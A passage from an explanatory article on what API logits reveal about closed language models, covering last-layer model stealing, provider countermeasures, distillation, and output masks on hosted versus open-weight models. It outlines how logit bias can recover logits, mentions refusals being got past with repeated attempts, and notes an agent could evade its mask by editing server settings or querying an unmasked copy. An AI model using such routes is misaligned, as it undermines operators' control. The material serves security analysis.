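| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The estimates are for attacks that the researchers chose not to run, to protect the weights.

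Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of logprobs from gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000 and found a drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since widths are usually powers of two and corrupted data can only raise the estimate. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, so they thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about as many for each token, though this estimate depends on their guess about the width.

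Neither study came close to copying a whole model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer. In their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they explain that the attack probably can't reach earlier layers because it relies on a purely linear step, and a single non-linear step would break it. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) likewise treats the last layer as the one piece that an outsider can recover cheaply.

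Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers should leave the leak unfixed because customers could use it to detect unannounced changes. If the logits change but still combine in the same way, the provider may have altered a hidden prompt. If they combine differently, the last layer has changed.

### How Google and OpenAI changed their services

Carlini and colleagues notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its service after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both limited the use of logit bias and logprobs in the same request. Anthropic's service had never accepted a logit bias, so it was not vulnerable.

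A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* wrote that logit bias still influenced which token the model picked but no longer changed the reported logprobs. OpenAI still documented logit bias in July 2026 and warned that a bias of -100 blocks a token only "in most cases".

These changes made the attack more expensive but did not prevent it. A customer who can set a token's bias but can't see logprobs can raise the bias until the model outputs that token. The bias needed shows how far the token's logit was below the highest one. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that this takes 800,000 requests for one full set of logits, compared with 20,000 to 133,000 when the service reports logprobs.

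Carlini and colleagues also suggested replacing the bias with a list of banned tokens, a simple mask that they expected to prevent their attack. Providers could therefore offer some hard controls without the leak.

The list of forbidden tokens would have to be short, however. With greedy decoding, forbidding the top token reveals the second, forbidding both reveals the third, and so on. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) showed in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that a complete ranking of the vocabulary is enough to approximate the last layer, even without probabilities. A ranking of only the top few tokens is not enough. The service would also have to report logprobs from before the mask is applied, because if a mask allows only two tokens, their renormalized probabilities give the exact difference between their logits.

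### What else logits reveal

Later research found further leaks, most of them small. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues worked out which number format a model uses for its logits. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit numbers, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format.

Logits also carry information about the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) trained classifiers on the 20 highest logits. The classifiers did better than chance at predicting details that the query had not asked about, sometimes from as few as 100 examples. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work that used model outputs to reconstruct hidden prompts, which is a concern for companies that build products on closed models and want to keep their instructions secret.

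Other leaks take too much computation to exploit. Most models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last layer, so all possible hidden vectors lie on a sphere. The last layer stretches that sphere into an ellipse with many dimensions. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) recovered this ellipse for a model with a width of 64, which revealed more about the last layer than the 2024 attacks could. But the computing time grows with the sixth power of the width, so recovering the ellipse at a width of 4,096 would take about 69 billion times as long.

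*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in logits across whole sequences of tokens, without assuming anything about the model's design. It is not yet clear how much more an outsider could learn from this.

A provider could instead return slightly altered logits. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes changes that hide the rank while keeping the model useful. Customers could still mask the altered logits, but the odds among the permitted tokens would shift.

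### Copying a model from its text

Distillation (training one model on another's outputs) is a larger commercial threat than the loss of one layer. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) explains that providers see token probabilities and reasoning traces as potential leaks of intellectual property, because competitors can train on them without paying the original development costs.

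Probabilities make good training data because they cover every possible token, while text contains only the chosen ones, but text is often enough. *DistillGuard* (2026) cites Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM, three 2023 models trained on text from commercial services. It estimates that making an approximate copy of a model's capabilities takes a few thousand requests and costs tens of dollars. It also reports tests in which defenses that alter the output generally failed to prevent distillation.

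Withholding logits therefore makes distillation less efficient but doesn't stop it.

### What providers have said

There is little public evidence of why providers withhold logits. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI gave competition and safety as reasons for not describing the model's design, as Carlini and colleagues note. Those reasons explain why the company would want to hide a model's width, but OpenAI was not discussing logits there. The clearest evidence that security influenced access to logits is the timing of the 2024 changes, which Carlini and colleagues describe as a response to their attack.

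Google has since restricted logprobs further. On its developer forum, J_Kvt asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash returned no logprobs when Gemini 2.5 Flash did (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). Someone replied that this was intended and applied to all 3.X models, but gave no reason.

Other explanations come from outside the companies. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues thought full outputs were probably too large and expensive to send. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 500-token answer would come with 200 megabytes of logits. In 2026, they wrote that providers had "presumably" restricted token probabilities to prevent attacks.

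### Running a customer's code on the provider's server

A provider could keep the logits on its own server and let customers upload logits processors. The obstacles can be inferred from how servers work, but providers may have other reasons for not offering this.

One reason for providers not to run customers' own logit processors is that a slow one delays every request in the batch. Suppose a server generates a token for each of 128 requests every 10 milliseconds. If one customer's logit processor adds 50 milliseconds, the step takes 60, and all 128 requests slow from 100 tokens per second to about 17. The provider could impose a time limit, but when a processor exceeded it, the provider would have to either stop the request or continue without the mask.

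Security is harder to solve. In vLLM's current design, a logits processor receives the logits for the whole batch, including those for other customers' requests. The provider could isolate each customer's code and pass it only one row, though this would be somewhat slower. Even then, the code could encode that row's logits in the model's answer, because it controls which token the sampler picks.

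A grammar avoids this problem because it is data that the provider's own engine reads, so the customer's code never has access to the logits. This may be why OpenAI accepts grammars but not logit processors. Grammars still carry some risk, since regular expressions have hung vLLM servers.

### A round trip for every token

Alternatively, the customer could compute the mask on their own machine and send it to the provider at every step. They would need only the latest token and the model's vocabulary, not the logits, and the masks are small enough to send quickly.

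The main drawback is delay. Suppose the model needs 10 milliseconds per token, and a message to the customer and back takes 50. The GPU can calculate the next logits while it waits for the mask, so each token takes 50 milliseconds in total. A 500-token answer then takes 25 seconds instead of 5. The provider also has to keep the request's data in GPU memory five times as long, which leaves less room for other customers.

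If the customer rented a computer in the same data center, the round trip might take only 1 millisecond, and the mask would arrive before the logits were ready. Delay is a good reason not to offer remote masks over the open internet, but a provider could still offer them to customers within the data center.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Customers who need a rule that no provider offers can host an open-weight model, but the best of these models are less capable than the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the leading open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the leading closed models since January. The difference on its index, which combines many measures of capability, was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

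In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured the gap in cyber skills only and put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of that kind.

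Newer results don't show the gap closing. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 and found it better than GLM-5.2 at cyber tasks but still far behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of a 6 to 7 month gap for GLM-5.3, based on Epoch's cyber index. The difference from AISI's figure may only reflect the different tests.

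How much this matters depends on the job. The online shop loses almost nothing if a model from six months ago could already read a refund request correctly, but a company that needs the best available programming agent may lose a lot.

### Hardware and operation

The GPUs have to hold all of a model's parameters in memory. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025, has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 470 gigabytes, which requires at least six GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Storing each parameter in one byte cuts this to three GPUs but may reduce quality. Requests in progress need additional memory.

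Smaller models need far less memory. Gemma 4 31B would take up about 16 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, which fits on a high-end consumer graphics card. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year.

Hosting an open-weight model can cost more than its advertised price suggests, because a company that hosts a model alone pays for the GPU whether or not it is busy. At advertised prices, AISI calculated that a test run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 with the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those are the prices that the models' developers charge for access to their own servers, which many customers share.

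At the speeds MLC measured with Llama-3.1-8B, a GPU that costs $2 an hour would produce a million tokens for $5.79 when it handles one request at a time and $0.29 when it handles 128 at once. If the GPU is idle for most of the day, the cost per token is many times higher.

The company also needs staff to install security fixes, rewrite custom processors when the interface changes, repeat the tests after each upgrade and respond when the server fails at night. For a small application, their salaries may cost more than the hardware.

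In return, the company gets privacy and stability as well as custom masks. AISI notes that a privately hosted model sends no data to its developer, and that no provider can change or withdraw it. The company's controls will therefore keep working until it changes something itself, whereas a provider's logprob setting can disappear with the next model.

### Whom a mask binds

A mask constrains only the output of the server that runs it. Whoever controls that server can turn the mask off, often by changing a single setting:

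| Who runs the model | Who can't avoid the mask | Who can |
|---|---|---|
| The provider of a closed model | its customers, if the provider makes the mask compulsory | the provider, or anyone who steals the weights |
| A company that hosts an open-weight model for others | customers, as long as they use that host | the host, and customers who switch to another host or run the model themselves |
| A company that hosts an open-weight model for its own use | employees and users without access to the server | the company's administrators, and anyone else who downloads the weights |

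This is enough for the online shop, which wants to stop its own assistant from paying forbidden refunds and has no reason to remove the mask. It doesn't matter to the shop that a stranger could run the same model without one.

However, if a developer or government wants to stop everyone from using a model to write malware, publishing a mask with the weights isn't enough, because the developer can't make anyone run it. AISI makes the same point about monitoring, filters and user bans, which all depend on controlling access to the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can never again impose these measures on every copy.

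A model trained to refuse harmful requests keeps that training when someone else runs it, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. AISI didn't need to reverse it in its tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the cyber tasks, AISI got past the refusals with a few repeated attempts.

A model acting as an agent may also be able to bypass its mask if it has permission to edit the server's settings or to send requests to an unmasked copy of itself. The mask affects only the tokens that pass through the sampler it is applied to, so the operator has to prevent this with access controls outside the model.
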